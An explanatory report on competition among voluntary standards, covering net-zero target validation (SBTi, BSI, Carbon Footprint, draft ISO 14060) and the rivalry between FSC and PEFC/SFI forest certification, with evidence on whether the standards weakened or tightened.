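# Competing climate-target standards and firms' choice of lenient certifiers

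## Who writes a standard, who checks it, and what a firm can choose

A voluntary standard is a set of requirements that a company may choose to meet so that outsiders can trust something they cannot easily check, such as how it manages a forest or whether it has a workable plan for cutting its emissions. In many industries, several organizations write such standards, and others check companies against them and grant certificates or labels. These organizations compete for the companies they judge. Since rival forest labels appeared in the 1990s, critics and defenders have argued about whether this competition makes approval easier to get.

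Water Plus, the largest retailer of water to businesses in the United Kingdom, is a recent example from climate policy. It aims to reach net zero by 2040 by cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to a small amount and counterbalancing the rest. Two organizations have approved its plans. Carbon Footprint Ltd, a consultancy that runs its own net-zero standard, approved them first. Water Plus announced at the time that its planned cuts went further than the path to 1.5°C of warming requires, and H2O Global News' *Water Plus Gains Net Zero Standard Aligned to Science-Based Targets* repeated the claim. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), the largest validator of corporate climate targets, approved the plans later, as Energy Live News' *Water Plus carbon reduction targets officially backed by science* reported on 31 July 2026.

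Water Plus could have chosen another certifier. BSI, the British standards institution, audits companies against its Net Zero Pathway and issues a certificate and a "Mark of Trust". Planet Mark has a certification programme with four levels. The Carbon Trust's *Route to Net Zero Standard* combines certification with advice from the Carbon Trust's own experts. Nothing here suggests that Water Plus was looking for a lenient certifier, since it applied for a second certificate, which a company content with the easiest one would have had little reason to do.

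Companies want approval partly for their reputation and partly because the law is getting stricter about unsupported claims. According to Linklaters' *ISO consults on draft international net zero standard*, European Union consumer law is introducing a requirement for independent experts to verify environmental claims about future performance.

### The chain from standard-setter to buyer

Forest certification has the clearest division of labour. Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, describes it for the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), one of two globally recognized forest labels. FSC writes the standard. A forest firm that wants the label hires a certifier, a separate company that audits the forest every year. An accreditation body, Assurance Services International (ASI), licenses the certifiers and inspects each of them at least once a year. Its inspectors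 either watch an audit or visit the forest afterwards and compare what they find with the certifier's report. If ASI suspends a certifier, that certifier's forest clients have six months to hire another. Paper mills, shoppers and investors rely on the label without seeing any of these checks.

The forest firm pays the certifier. Isman, who surveyed forest managers and collected 387 fee quotes, found a median fee of roughly 7,000 US dollars a year. FSC does not regulate these fees, and its own membership fee is only 55 to 160 dollars for a median-sized forest. Certifiers commonly pay the accreditation body for their licence. The buyer pays the certifier nothing and at most pays a higher price for the wood. That premium has reached 56 percent for some tropical timber but is often absent. Small surveys suggest that the extra revenue covers the full cost of certification for only about half of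 the certified forests.

The firm being audited pays for the audit, but other people rely on it. The firm may well dislike the result, because every violation the certifier reports costs it money. A certifier that finds five or more major violations in one audit must suspend the certificate. If it finds fewer, it must return after three months and suspend the certificate unless the firm has corrected them.

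Climate targets have the same roles, but fewer organizations fill them. SBTi, a charity, writes the standard, and its subsidiary SBTi Services validates targets (SBTi, 2026). The company pays for validation. A booking form that SBTi used in 2024 quoted the applicant a price and offered to waive it for some companies with yearly revenue under $1 billion. SBTi Services also sells help with preparation. For a fixed fee based on company size, its *Readiness Assessment Service* provides a report and a call with an analyst about the client's target-setting options. The Science Based Targets Network, a sister initiative for nature targets, appointed a separate validator, the Accountability Accelerator. According to Trellis' *Science Based Targets Network taps independent reviewer*, SBTi was still separating its validation work from the rest at that time.

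Carbon Footprint Ltd combines even more roles. Its *Your Pathway to Net Zero* advertises a standard, software, consultants and carbon credits "under one roof", while also describing every stage as third-party verified. BSI is accredited to check a company's carbon footprint, but it then audits the reduction plan against a scheme it wrote itself, which draws on the net-zero guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Your organisation has committed to achieve net zero*, a BSI-sponsored article in BusinessGreen, acknowledges that BSI's Pathway "is not a standard" and adds that BSI will work with targets that another organization has already validated.

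ISO is now turning those guidelines into a full standard, ISO 14060, and released a draft for comment in 2026. The table compares its arrangements with those of the other two.

| | FSC forest certification | SBTi target validation | Draft ISO 14060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | FSC | SBTi | ISO, through national standards bodies |
| Who checks the firm | A licensed certifier that the firm picks | SBTi Services, SBTi's subsidiary | The firm itself, a customer, or an outside body |
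| Who controls the checker | ASI, which FSC owns | SBTi, by contract | National accreditation organizations, where the outside body is accredited |
| Who pays the checker | The forest firm | The company | The company, if it hires an outside body |

Under the draft ISO standard, a company could in principle approve its own plan. ISO explains that its neutrality rules prevent an international standard from prescribing who does the checking, though governments may do so when they refer to the standard in law. It also notes that outsiders find claims more credible when an accredited third party has examined them.

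### Validation, verification and the three scopes

ISO uses "validation" to mean judging whether the assumptions behind a statement about the future, such as a plan to reach net zero, are reasonable. "Verification" means determining whether reported results, such as last year's emissions, are reliable. SBTi's *Key Terms* makes the same distinction between the plausibility of a claim and its truth. Everyday usage is looser. For example, a heading in Water Plus's announcement refers to an "SBTi verified" target, although a company's 2040 emissions cannot be verified in 2026.

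The difference affects how easily anyone can catch a lenient examiner. If an FSC certifier overlooks illegal logging, an ASI inspector can visit the same forest and see the stumps. A second expert can dispute the assumptions in an implausible plan that a validator accepted, but the outcome that would settle the dispute is years or decades away.

SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026), part of Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, states that neither SBTi nor any validation body it recognizes independently verifies the emissions data that companies submit. Responsibility for the data stays with the company and any outside assurance provider it uses. Larger companies (at least 1,000 employees or 450 million euros in turnover, with lower thresholds in rich countries) must obtain such assurance for specified information. A large company may therefore have its target and its data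 checked by different organizations, and it may be able to choose who checks its data even if it cannot choose who validates its target.

Those figures fall into three groups, or scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources a firm owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from its suppliers, its customers and the use of its products, and for many firms it is by far the largest.

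A standard-setter's rules on how much of Scope 3 a target must include, and how steeply those emissions must fall, can matter far more than anything it requires of a company's own offices. Water Plus, for example, has committed to cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42 percent and Scope 3 emissions by 25 percent by the 2030 financial year, from a 2024/25 base, and it gives the combined cut as 25.3 percent. If *x* is the share of Scope 1 and 2 in the emissions the target covers, then 42*x* + 25(1 − *x*) = 25.3, so *x* is about 0.02. If the published figures are exact, about 98 percent of the covered emissions arise outside the company, and its plan relies on the net-zero targets of the water wholesalers that supply it. The target excludes emissions from homeworking and business hotel stays.

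### Four choices open to a firm

A firm can choose between standards. For example, a forest owner who finds FSC's requirements too costly can turn to a scheme recognized by the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), FSC's industry-backed rival. Standard shopping means picking the standard that requires the least for the recognition it brings.

A firm can also choose between certifiers under one standard, where every certifier grants the same label and buyers cannot tell the certifiers apart. Choosing the one likely to be most lenient is called certifier shopping. Isman estimates that forest firms would pay on average over 4,000 dollars more for an FSC certifier that reports one standard deviation fewer violations than its competitor. Firms also choose certifiers for other reasons. People in the industry told her that fees, local offices and existing relationships matter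 as well as rigor, and forest firms switched certifiers in only 3 percent of the yearly decisions she recorded.

A firm can make choices within a standard, without changing its label or examiner. SBTi's Version 2.0 lets companies frame a target in several ways, which it calls target-setting options, and a firm that takes the least demanding one is option shopping. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) warns that firms with similar businesses might have quite different targets, and that some might use a new flexibility clause to leave the emissions from customers' use of their products out of their near-term targets. An outsider who sees only that SBTi has approved two firms' targets will not see how the targets differ.

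Finally, a firm can leave a standard or never apply. In 2014 FSC began to require that certified forests keep at least 80 percent of their intact forest landscape, large areas still in their natural state. Isman and her co-authors found that Russian logging concessions with such landscape then became less likely to get or keep FSC certification than concessions without it. Because firms can opt out, even a voluntary standard-setter with no rivals is limited in what it can require.

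Firms can sometimes choose between versions of a single standard. SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* allows companies to submit targets under either Version 1.3.1 or Version 2.0 from early 2027 until 31 January 2028, and mentions the "flexibilities" of the older version as a benefit of using it. A company that compares the two versions is acting much like one that shops among competing standards, except that one standard-setter controls both versions and has set the date when the choice ends.

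### Telling a race from sorting

A race to the bottom occurs when standard-setters or certifiers lower their demands over time to win or keep clients. The opposite is ratcheting up, in which rivals raise their demands because buyers, campaigners or governments compare them, and those that lag behind lose reputation or business. A third possibility is simple sorting, in which strict and lenient standards coexist, each firm chooses the one that suits it, and neither standard changes.

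Sorting can look like a race. Suppose that one standard has ten requirements and its rival has six, and that over five years the stricter one's share of certified firms falls from 70 to 40 percent. The average number of requirements a certified firm meets then falls from 8.8 to 7.6, although neither standard has changed. A firm's choice of the lenient standard therefore does not by itself show that anyone has lowered a standard. Nor does the arrival of a weaker label, which leaves the older labels unchanged. Sorting may still harm buyers who cannot tell one label from another, but clearer labels might be enough to prevent that. A race calls for something that stops standard-setters or certifiers from becoming more lenient.

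To tell the patterns apart, an observer has to follow the same standard or certifier across at least two dates. For a standard, this means comparing what successive editions cover, how precise their rules are, and what level of performance they require. A race to loosen standards would produce looser later editions, but a looser edition does not prove there was a race, since a standard-setter may drop a rule because it proved unworkable. The evidence for a race is much stronger if the standard-setter loosened its rules after losing clients to a rival, and if comparable standard-setters without rivals did not loosen theirs. Evidence of ratcheting up needs the same care, because a standard-setter may tighten its rules for reasons unrelated to competitors.

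Changes in certifiers' rigor are harder to track, because certifiers can relax their audits while the text of the standard stays the same or even gets stricter. Raw counts of violations are a misleading measure of rigor. Isman explains that if the worst-run forests choose the most lenient certifiers, those certifiers may report more violations than rigorous ones because they have more to find. She therefore adjusts for each forest's characteristics and for how forests select their certifiers. However, her model takes certifiers' rigor as given rather than as something they adjust to attract clients. It can show that firms value leniency, which gives certifiers a motive to relax their audits, but it does not test whether they have done so.

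Lawmakers and researchers now face the question in artificial intelligence. Several proposals would have government license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to check AI developers against safety outcomes. A developer that could pick and pay its own examiner would have roughly the same relationship with it as the forest firm has with its certifier. Much of the work would also be validation, since the examiner would have to judge how a system will behave before most of its use.

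## How forest certification split into rival schemes, 1993 to 2005

Forest certification began after governments failed to agree on forestry rules. Preparations for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro produced no forest convention, and the International Tropical Timber Organization, an intergovernmental body, refused to act on eco-labelling. In 1993 environmental groups, led by the World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF), joined with forest companies and timber traders to found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Environmentalists hoped it would become the only global standard for forestry. *The Effectiveness of Non-State Governance Schemes* (Gulbrandsen 2005) describes how forest owners and the timber industry soon built alternatives in Europe and North America.

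In the United States, the American Forest and Paper Association, a trade body, set up the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). In Europe, resistance to FSC came mostly from families and other small owners. They felt that environmental groups dominated FSC, and they objected to its strict rules and the cost of adapting to them. FSC also did not let small owners get certified as a group at first. ISO 14001, a general environmental management standard approved in 1996, gave them another route to a certificate, but it contains no rules about forests and gave owners no label to show that their forestry met a standard.

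National forestry groups from several European countries therefore set up the Pan European Forest Certification Council in 1998 and 1999. It took its present name in 2003 but kept the initials PEFC. SFI joined around 2005, according to Jon Entine, a commentator hostile to FSC.

### Who decides

FSC is a membership organization with three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests. It has over 1,200 members in more than 90 countries, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The members elect the board and vote on motions. Before the October 2025 assembly, they debated 49 motions, of which 36 reached a vote and 16 passed. A working group in each country turns FSC's ten global principles into a national standard. The three interests take part equally in that group, and FSC's international board must approve the standard. Forest owners therefore take part at every stage,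 but environmental and social groups together can outnumber them.

Under PEFC, a national body writes a scheme, and PEFC checks it against a framework that originally came from criteria agreed by European forest ministers. If PEFC endorses the scheme, forests certified under it can use the PEFC label. Whoever runs the national process therefore holds much of the power. PEFC's *Statistics, facts & figures* (2025) counts 49 countries with endorsed systems.

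In Norway, the forest owners' federation and the paper company Norske Skog started a project called Living Forests in 1995. WWF Norway, another conservation group, labour organizations and two ministries took part, and in 1998 all of them agreed on 23 standards. The conservation groups then proposed adapting these to FSC's principles, in a process that would have given equal decision-making power to economic, environmental and social interests and to the Sámi, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. The owners refused and, without giving the conservation groups a say in the choice of label, combined the 23 standards with ISO 14001. PEFC endorsed the result in 2000.

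PEFC (2026) also lists 33 international members, mostly timber and paper companies and their trade associations, along with an international trade union federation and a community-forestry organization. Neither WWF nor any other large environmental campaign group is on the list.

### Sweden and Chile

Sweden had both large forest companies and many small owners, and the two groups chose different schemes. In 1996 WWF Sweden and the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation brought both groups and the Sámi into an FSC working group. The Sámi, whose reindeer graze in northern forests, made demands that fell mainly on small owners there. The small owners' associations objected to these demands, though the companies did not. The associations also disliked the strict environmental rules and were unsure whether their members could get certified as a group. They walked out in 1997, and the remaining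 members finished the world's first national FSC standard by the end of that year.

The companies had more to gain from FSC. Five of them controlled a third of Sweden's forest land, and they owned sawmills and paper mills that sold directly to foreign customers. Large buyers in Germany and Britain had publicly said they preferred FSC products, which persuaded two of the companies, AssiDomän and Korsnäs, to support FSC. The two pressed the rest of the industry to join the talks. Södra, the only owners' association with its own mills, faced some of the same pressure and was inclined to support FSC. But it left the talks when the other associations did, then led them in writing alternative standards so that they would not lose sales to the companies.

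By 2003 Sweden had about 10 million hectares certified under FSC and slightly more than 2 million under PEFC. *Not seeing the forest for the trees*, a study of Swedish certification, found that industrial and northern owners favoured FSC, while small owners in the south preferred PEFC.

The two groups overlap much more today. PEFC's Swedish area had reached 16.4 million hectares by December 2025, roughly eight times the 2003 figure. Depoorter and Marx (2022), in *Seeing the trees for the forest*, report that most FSC-certified forest in Sweden also has a PEFC certificate. This overlap is useful to Swedish mills because forest companies save on transport by sending timber to the nearest mill, regardless of who owns it, and a mill that receives wood with only a PEFC certificate cannot sell the product under the FSC label.

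In Chile, too, many forests ended up with both FSC and PEFC certificates. From 2005 to 2012, CERTFOR, a Chilean scheme that PEFC endorses, covered three to four times as much forest as FSC. FSC then expanded quickly in 2013 and 2014. By 2019 it covered about 13 percent of Chile's forests, more than PEFC did, and 70 percent of that area held both certificates, even though a company that wanted only the easiest approval could have used CERTFOR alone.

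Tricallotis, Kanowski and Gunningham (2019), in *The Drivers and Evolution of Competing Forest Certification Schemes*, studied why Chilean forestry businesses sought certification and kept it. Market access, public acceptance, the structure of the industry and old disputes over land all mattered. They conclude that the industry kept CERTFOR for political reasons, even though it and FSC had converged and FSC dominated the debate about sustainable forestry. One such reason may be bargaining power, since a company with a second label depends less on what FSC's members decide. In the 1990s, small forest owners in Sweden and Norway similarly feared that an FSC monopoly would let others dictate how they managed their forests.

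### Why owners chose one scheme or the other

Cost mattered most to small owners, because joining a scheme costs proportionally more for a small forest than for a large one. FSC's Swedish standard also required owners to set aside at least 5 percent of their productive forest permanently, whereas the Norwegian standards resulted in about 1 percent being set aside. Small private owners hold three-quarters of the forest in France and Austria. Depoorter and Marx found that PEFC covered 30 percent of the forest area in France and 83 percent in Austria, while FSC covered 0.2 percent or less in each.

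Even with schemes designed for small owners, Forest Trends (2005) noted that smallholders faced barriers under every certification scheme, especially where they had few cooperatives. How owners organized could make a large difference to how much land was certified. Norway's associations required members who sold timber through them to follow the Living Forests standards, and nearly all the country's productive forest became certified. Sweden's associations left the decision to each member, and only about a third of their members' land was certified.

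Buyers had the most influence when they accepted only one label. German publishers at first preferred FSC paper, but they relaxed this preference because FSC wood was scarce and small forest owners in several countries protested. Norwegian owners could therefore keep these customers without joining FSC. In the United States, the Green Building Council's LEED rating system for buildings gave credit only for FSC wood, and Entine writes that hundreds of cities required LEED. Even so, he puts FSC's share of certified timber in the American market at only a quarter, so demand from one group of buyers was evidently too small to persuade most owners to join FSC.

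Campaigners usually worked through these buyers. WWF organized retailers and manufacturers into groups that promoted FSC wood. The American group ForestEthics targeted companies that used SFI-certified packaging. Entine, who opposes such campaigns, acknowledges that ForestEthics persuaded at least 21 prominent brands to phase out the SFI label. Campaigns had less effect on forest owners who were not in serious conflict with environmentalists. Gulbrandsen suggests that this is partly why Norwegian owners could do without FSC. Swedish companies had a longer history of disputes over clear-cutting and herbicides, and he suggests they wanted the recognition that FSC brought.

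Governments influence the choice of scheme through subsidies and through the forests they own. Viet Nam began to subsidize certification in 2012, and its FSC area grew from about 15,000 hectares in 2011 to more than 200,000 in 2019. In Germany, the state of Hesse withdrew more than 340,000 hectares of state forest from FSC. According to *Indicator sustainable forestry*, published by the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), this was the main reason the certified share of forest fell by almost 4 percentage points in 2024.

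### How far each scheme spread

FSC's certified area grew from 21 million hectares in 2000 to 200 million in 2019. PEFC overtook it and remains larger, mainly because of North America, where SFI alone accounts for 145 million of PEFC's 296 million hectares. The table gives areas in millions of hectares. The PEFC figure for 2019 is the sum of the regional totals in PEFC (2019), and the FSC figure for 2024 is calculated from the 7.4 percent growth FSC reports for 2025.

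| | 2019–2020 | 2023–2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | 200 (2019) | 160 (end of 2024) | 171 |
| PEFC, including SFI | 319 (June 2019) | 297 (2024) | 296 |
| Both certificates | 95 (mid-2020) | 63 (mid-2023) | – |

The last row comes from the two organizations' joint estimates in PEFC (2021) and PEFC's *Facts and figures*. If the overlap is still about 63 million hectares, the two schemes together cover roughly 404 million hectares, or a tenth of the world's forests, down from 431 million hectares in mid-2017. Ben Gunneberg, PEFC's chief executive at the time, complained that every doubly certified hectare was "a hectare too much". PEFC quoted him as blaming double certification partly on buyers who accepted only one of the labels.

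FSC's growth had slowed well before its area shrank. Depoorter and Marx calculate that its certified area grew by an average of 18 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, but by only 1.7 percent a year from 2013 to 2019. They attribute part of the slowdown to saturation, because FSC already covered 45 to 100 percent of the forest in 12 countries, including Sweden, Poland and the United Kingdom. FSC also stopped growing in Canada and the United States, which together held a third of its area. It remained almost absent from low-income countries, where many forest managers lack the money and expertise to comply.

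Competition from PEFC explains some of the losses. The clearest case is South Korea, where six of the eight forest managers with FSC certificates left in 2018 and 2019. FSC's area there fell from almost 400,000 hectares to 36,000, while PEFC entered the country in 2019 and certified 450,000. Most of the managers that left were public agencies, which switched to PEFC. Depoorter and Marx suggest lower costs, less demanding requirements or better lobbying by PEFC as possible reasons, but their evidence doesn't show which of these mattered. In China, FSC's area fell from 3.4 million hectares to about 1 million after 2014, just as PEFC arrived, but Depoorter and Marx only infer that large state owners switched.

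The drop after 2021 probably has more to do with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine than with competition between the schemes. FSC's certified area had recovered to 226 million hectares by the middle of 2021, and Russia had supplied half of the increase since 2019. By 2025 FSC was working to keep Russian timber out of its supply chains, and Russia does not appear in PEFC's list of certified areas.

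Bösch (2025), in *How can we explain the uneven uptake of forest certification*, used data on 150 countries from 2002 to 2020 to relate the share of certified forest in each country to its economy, politics and trade. Certification was more common in countries that were richer and more politically stable, did more to control corruption, or exported more of their forest products, particularly to Europe. Countries with more environmental organizations had more FSC-certified forest but less PEFC-certified forest.

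Bösch's poster on the same research, *What explains the uneven uptake of forest certification at the global level* (2025), interprets this difference as support for the view that PEFC is friendlier to business. The difference also fits the Swedish and Norwegian histories, in which environmental groups promoted FSC and forest owners looked for an alternative. But national averages don't show why a particular owner chose a scheme, and environmental groups may be more active in countries where FSC was likely to succeed anyway.

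None of this evidence shows whether either standard became weaker. The Swedish split and the Korean switch could both have happened because firms chose the scheme that suited them, without either standard changing. *Sustainable Forestry in Sweden* (Gulbrandsen 2005) reports that competition brought the two Swedish schemes closer together. PEFC's scheme could have become stricter, FSC's more lenient, or both, and figures on certified area don't show which.

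## Whether the rival forest standards became weaker, 1995 to 2020

Researchers who studied the same forest schemes disagreed about how the standards were changing. Some described a race to the bottom and others a ratcheting up, while Gulbrandsen in Sweden and Tricallotis and colleagues in Chile found that rival schemes had grown more alike. In 2004 the political scientist Benjamin Cashore and his co-authors predicted that FSC and its American rival, SFI, would grow more alike but never become identical, because each wanted acceptance beyond its original supporters. Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2015) reported in *What Is the Evidence for Changes in Eco-Labeling Requirements?* that both were instead raising their requirements. In *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) added that the two standards were moving apart.

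They accept that bias explains part of the disagreement among scholars, but attribute much of it to studies measuring "stringency" in different ways. Grabs, Auld and Cashore noticed a similar problem across research on private regulation, where scholars with the same evidence reached "widely divergent answers". They link this divergence to theory, since some scholars expect calculated, strategic behaviour and others expect learning and experiment.

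### Tightening under public comparison, 1995 to 2005

In *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, Overdevest (2010) followed industry schemes in three countries from 1995 to 2005 and found that they became stricter. This happened even though forest owners and timber companies had set up the schemes to avoid FSC's demands, and so had a reason to keep them lenient. She attributes the change largely to critics who publicly compared the schemes with FSC and pointed out where they fell short. A scheme then had to fill the gaps or defend them to its customers, and the next comparison started from the revised text. Members might have preferred cheaper rules, but they could lose sales if their scheme looked much worse than FSC.

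Young schemes have gaps to fill even without criticism, so ten years of tightening does not by itself prove that the critics caused it. Buyers clearly took an interest in such comparisons, though. The US Green Building Council, whose LEED rating system gave credit only for FSC wood, tried to develop a formal test for comparing schemes. Wilson (2009) reported that its draft benchmark had 48 prerequisites and 32 credits, covering governance, labelling and auditing as well as forest management. A scheme would have to meet all the prerequisites and 40 percent of the credits before its wood counted towards a LEED credit. FSC would have to pass the same test instead of serving as the standard for other schemes, so in principle it could fail too.

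The result of a comparison also depends on which standards the critic picks. In a response published by BuildingGreen, SFI objected that a Yale comparison had used only FSC's Pacific Coast standard, a very prescriptive one that covered about 2 percent of FSC-certified land in North America. FSC had more than 25 endorsed standards worldwide, some far less prescriptive, while SFI applied a single standard across the continent. SFI had an interest in the outcome, but its objection is fair, because a scheme that looks much weaker than FSC on the Pacific coast may look similar to it elsewhere.

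### Scope, prescriptiveness and performance level

Judge-Lord and colleagues divide stringency into three measures. Scope is the range of issues a standard addresses. Prescriptiveness is how far it binds firms to specific requirements instead of leaving decisions to them. Performance level, which they also call the policy setting, is how demanding a requirement is.

Rules about streams show why it helps to distinguish a standard's scope, performance level and prescriptiveness. Trees on a bank shade the water and hold the soil, so forest standards often restrict logging in a strip beside the stream, called a buffer. Suppose the first edition of a standard advises owners to leave a 30-metre buffer along streams and around wetlands, but lets a forester decide otherwise. The second edition drops wetlands and requires a 15-metre buffer along every stream, with no exceptions. Its scope has shrunk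 and its performance level has halved, but it has become more prescriptive. Researchers could honestly disagree about whether the standard got weaker or stricter.

The three measures also do not show whether streams are safer under the second edition. If foresters had been using their discretion to leave only 10 metres on average, a firm minimum of 15 would protect more trees than the old advice did. McDermott, Cashore and Noah (2008) had similarly distinguished a rule's approach from its threshold in *Differences that 'matter'?*, using buffers as their example.

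Differences in law also make the standards harder to compare. McDermott, Cashore and Kanowski (2009), in *Setting the Bar*, compared forest-practice rules in 47 jurisdictions and found that private standards tend to follow differences in public policy. A rule that looks strict may therefore require little beyond what the law already requires of owners, and a standard may tighten because a legislature changed the law, even without competition from a rival standard.

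### FSC and SFI in the United States, 2008 to 2016

FSC and SFI together cover a third of commercially harvested timberland in the United States, including most corporate-owned land. Judge-Lord and colleagues coded both American standards from 2008 to 2016 on 48 social and environmental issues taken from a Green Building Council report. They measured a standard's scope as the share of these issues it addressed, and its prescriptiveness as the share for which it set a prescriptive requirement. Using a fixed list keeps researchers from choosing only the issues on which a favourite scheme does well.

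Performance levels cannot be added up in this way, because a limit on the size of a clear-cut and a duty to consult neighbours have no common unit. The researchers therefore compared most performance levels in words, issue by issue, and found that some of the differences were large.

| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Turning forest into other land | Prohibited, except in limited areas with clear long-term conservation benefits | No specific policy |
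| Threatened species | Survey for vulnerable species or assume they are present | Run a programme to protect them at known sites |
| Old-growth forest | Normally map it as conservation forest and leave the oldest trees | Support conservation programmes |
| Indigenous peoples | Obtain free, prior and informed consent on public and private land | Adopt a written policy on respecting their rights |
| Public reporting and consultation | Required on public and private land | Required on public land |

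The researchers found little difference in scope between the standards and no significant change in either. SFI often contained language similar to FSC's but without the costlier mandatory thresholds. Both standards became more prescriptive over the period, but FSC did so by more, which widened the gap. The researchers call this pattern "upwardly divergent".

An invented example shows how the same record can support several of the earlier conclusions. Suppose that FSC goes from having prescriptive requirements on 20 of 48 issues to having them on 36, and SFI goes from 10 to 16, while both address nearly all 48 throughout. Looking at each standard separately shows ratcheting up. Subtracting one count from the other shows the gap doubling from 10 to 20, and counting only the issues addressed makes the two standards look equally demanding.

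The two schemes also added different kinds of rules. FSC's additions were more likely to impose costs on firms, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. Judge-Lord and colleagues suggest that an industry scheme, besides certifying individual firms, gets companies to contribute to things that help the whole industry, such as its reputation. For example, SFI (2022) has objectives for forestry research, training and education, which timber companies might well want from one another even without scrutiny from environmental groups. A count of prescriptive requirements gives such a rule the same weight as one that stops a company from cutting valuable trees.

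The timing of revisions also affects the result. SFI made a series of small changes, whereas FSC's American branch adopted a new national standard with far more requirements than the previous national template. That standard was approved in July 2010 (FSC-US, 2010), and its replacement took effect only on 1 April 2026 (FSC, 2026). A study that began in 2011 would have missed this increase in FSC's requirements and could have found SFI catching up. Owners already working under a demanding regional standard, such as the Pacific Coast one, may have noticed a smaller change in 2010 than the national comparison implies.

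Competition is only one possible cause of these changes. Both schemes began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, and Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one was reacting to the other or both to something else. The Green Building Council may have influenced both schemes, since its 2009 draft encouraged forest managers to calculate how much carbon their forests store. There was also no similar American scheme without rivals to compare them with.

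The researchers deliberately left auditing and enforcement out, so their results describe only what the standards required on paper.

### The 2014 rule on intact forests

FSC required certified forests to keep at least 80 percent of their intact landscape. This was a hard test of a voluntary standard because compliance could require a firm to cut less wood, while many other forestry rules only change how it logs. Isman and her co-authors wanted to know whether a label could persuade companies to accept a limit on production.

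They combined maps of logging concessions with satellite data on forests and with FSC's certification and audit records, in countries that have large intact areas. They then compared how certification changed after 2014 in concessions with intact landscape and in concessions without any, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that 40 percent of each group held certificates before the rule. If the share then fell to 30 percent among concessions with intact landscape but rose to 45 percent among the rest, the estimated effect of the rule would be −15 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

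This comparison produced the Russian result, a relative fall in FSC certification among concessions with intact landscape. Attributing the fall to the rule assumes that certification would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups. That could be false if, for instance, intact forest tends to be remote and rising transport costs made certified logging there less profitable. A firm that gave up FSC might have joined PEFC or gone without any label, and these two outcomes have different implications for competition between standards.

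Isman and her co-authors also found signs that the rule helped conserve intact landscape in certified forests. They could not explain how, because they found no reduction in tree-cover loss within that landscape. Perhaps firms built fewer roads, since a road can break up an intact area while removing few trees. Or the firms with the most damaging plans may have left FSC, which would improve the average among the remaining forests without saving any trees.

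FSC's decision matters as much as the firms' response in judging whether there was a race to the bottom. FSC imposed a costly rule even though firms could leave for rival standards. A standard-setter interested only in certifying more land would have had little reason to do that. A likely explanation is that forest owners do not control FSC's votes.

### Effects on the forests themselves

Most tests of certification compare FSC forest with similar forest that has no certificate. Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues reviewed these tests in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*, and the table lists the main results by country.

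| Country | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | FSC | 13 percent less conversion of natural forest to plantations |
| Indonesia | FSC | Less forest loss around villages with certified logging |
| Brazil (Amazon) | FSC | Lower likelihood of deforestation |
| Peru | FSC | 0.1 percent less forest loss in one of three regions; no difference in separate research on logging concessions |
| Cameroon | FSC | 0.03 percent less forest loss in one of four regions |
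| Mexico | FSC | No reduction in deforestation |
| Russia | FSC | Similar timber harvests and large-scale clear-cutting |
| Sweden | FSC and PEFC | No reduction in forest degradation |

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests would overstate the effect of certification if well-run forests were the ones that sought it. In most of these countries, the researchers therefore matched certified areas with otherwise similar uncertified ones. Where the effect is still zero, the standard may require too little, certifiers may not enforce it, or firms may have joined because they already met it.

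Sweden is the only country in the table with a result for PEFC, and the data there are unusually good. Owners must notify the Swedish Forest Agency before felling, and its inspectors visit a random sample of sites before the felling and again about a year later. In 2014 researchers had owners surveyed by phone to learn which held certificates. They found that certification had not reduced damage to environmentally important areas, and had not increased the number of trees and tall stumps left standing or the area set aside for conservation.

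Poor compliance may be part of the reason. The Swedish standards required owners to leave at least ten trees and three tall stumps per hectare, but WWF reviewed audit reports from 1997 to 2005 and found that most major violations involved missing trees and dead wood or a failure to conserve habitats. FSC and PEFC also had very similar requirements in Sweden by then, so the Swedish result provides little evidence of what a much stricter label would achieve. The result covers only small private owners, because all the large companies held FSC certificates and researchers had no uncertified companies to compare them with.

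Dröge and colleagues studied certification and forest loss in more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019. They expected countries with more certified forest to lose less forest, and they expected FSC to do better than PEFC because FSC's standard is stricter. They used three satellite datasets, covering all tree-cover loss, temporary loss caused by forestry, and the net change in forest between 2000 and 2020. After controlling for income, population, corruption and other influences, they found no significant link between certification and reduced forest loss.

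National figures can hide a real effect, as Dröge and colleagues acknowledge. FSC covered about 5 percent of the world's forest in 2019. If a country had 5 percent of its forest certified, and certification cut loss in that forest by 13 percent (the figure for conversion in Chile), national loss would fall by only about 0.65 percent, assuming certified and uncertified forests would otherwise lose trees at the same rate. A bad fire season would obscure a change that small.

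Boubacar and Sissoko's *Sustainable forest management through certification and wood products trade* was more favourable to FSC, finding that its certification significantly increased forest cover, most of all in low- and middle-income countries. The study used data on 70 countries from 2000 to 2021. Its model predicts a country's forest cover from the previous year's cover, FSC certification, and factors such as farmland, population and trade in logs. Earlier work on 87 countries in 2005 had also linked FSC, but not PEFC, to less deforestation.

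Dröge and colleagues note that both favourable results depend on forest figures that governments report to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Satellite data may give a different answer, and are probably the safer guide to changes in tree cover because they don't depend on how each government counts its forests. But Dröge and colleagues also had only national totals for certification. The case for FSC is stronger in places such as Chile and Indonesia, where researchers could compare particular areas.

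### How buyers shaped the competition

The evidence on written rules counts against a race to the bottom. Industry schemes tightened their standards when critics compared them with FSC, and FSC kept adding costly requirements while competing with them.

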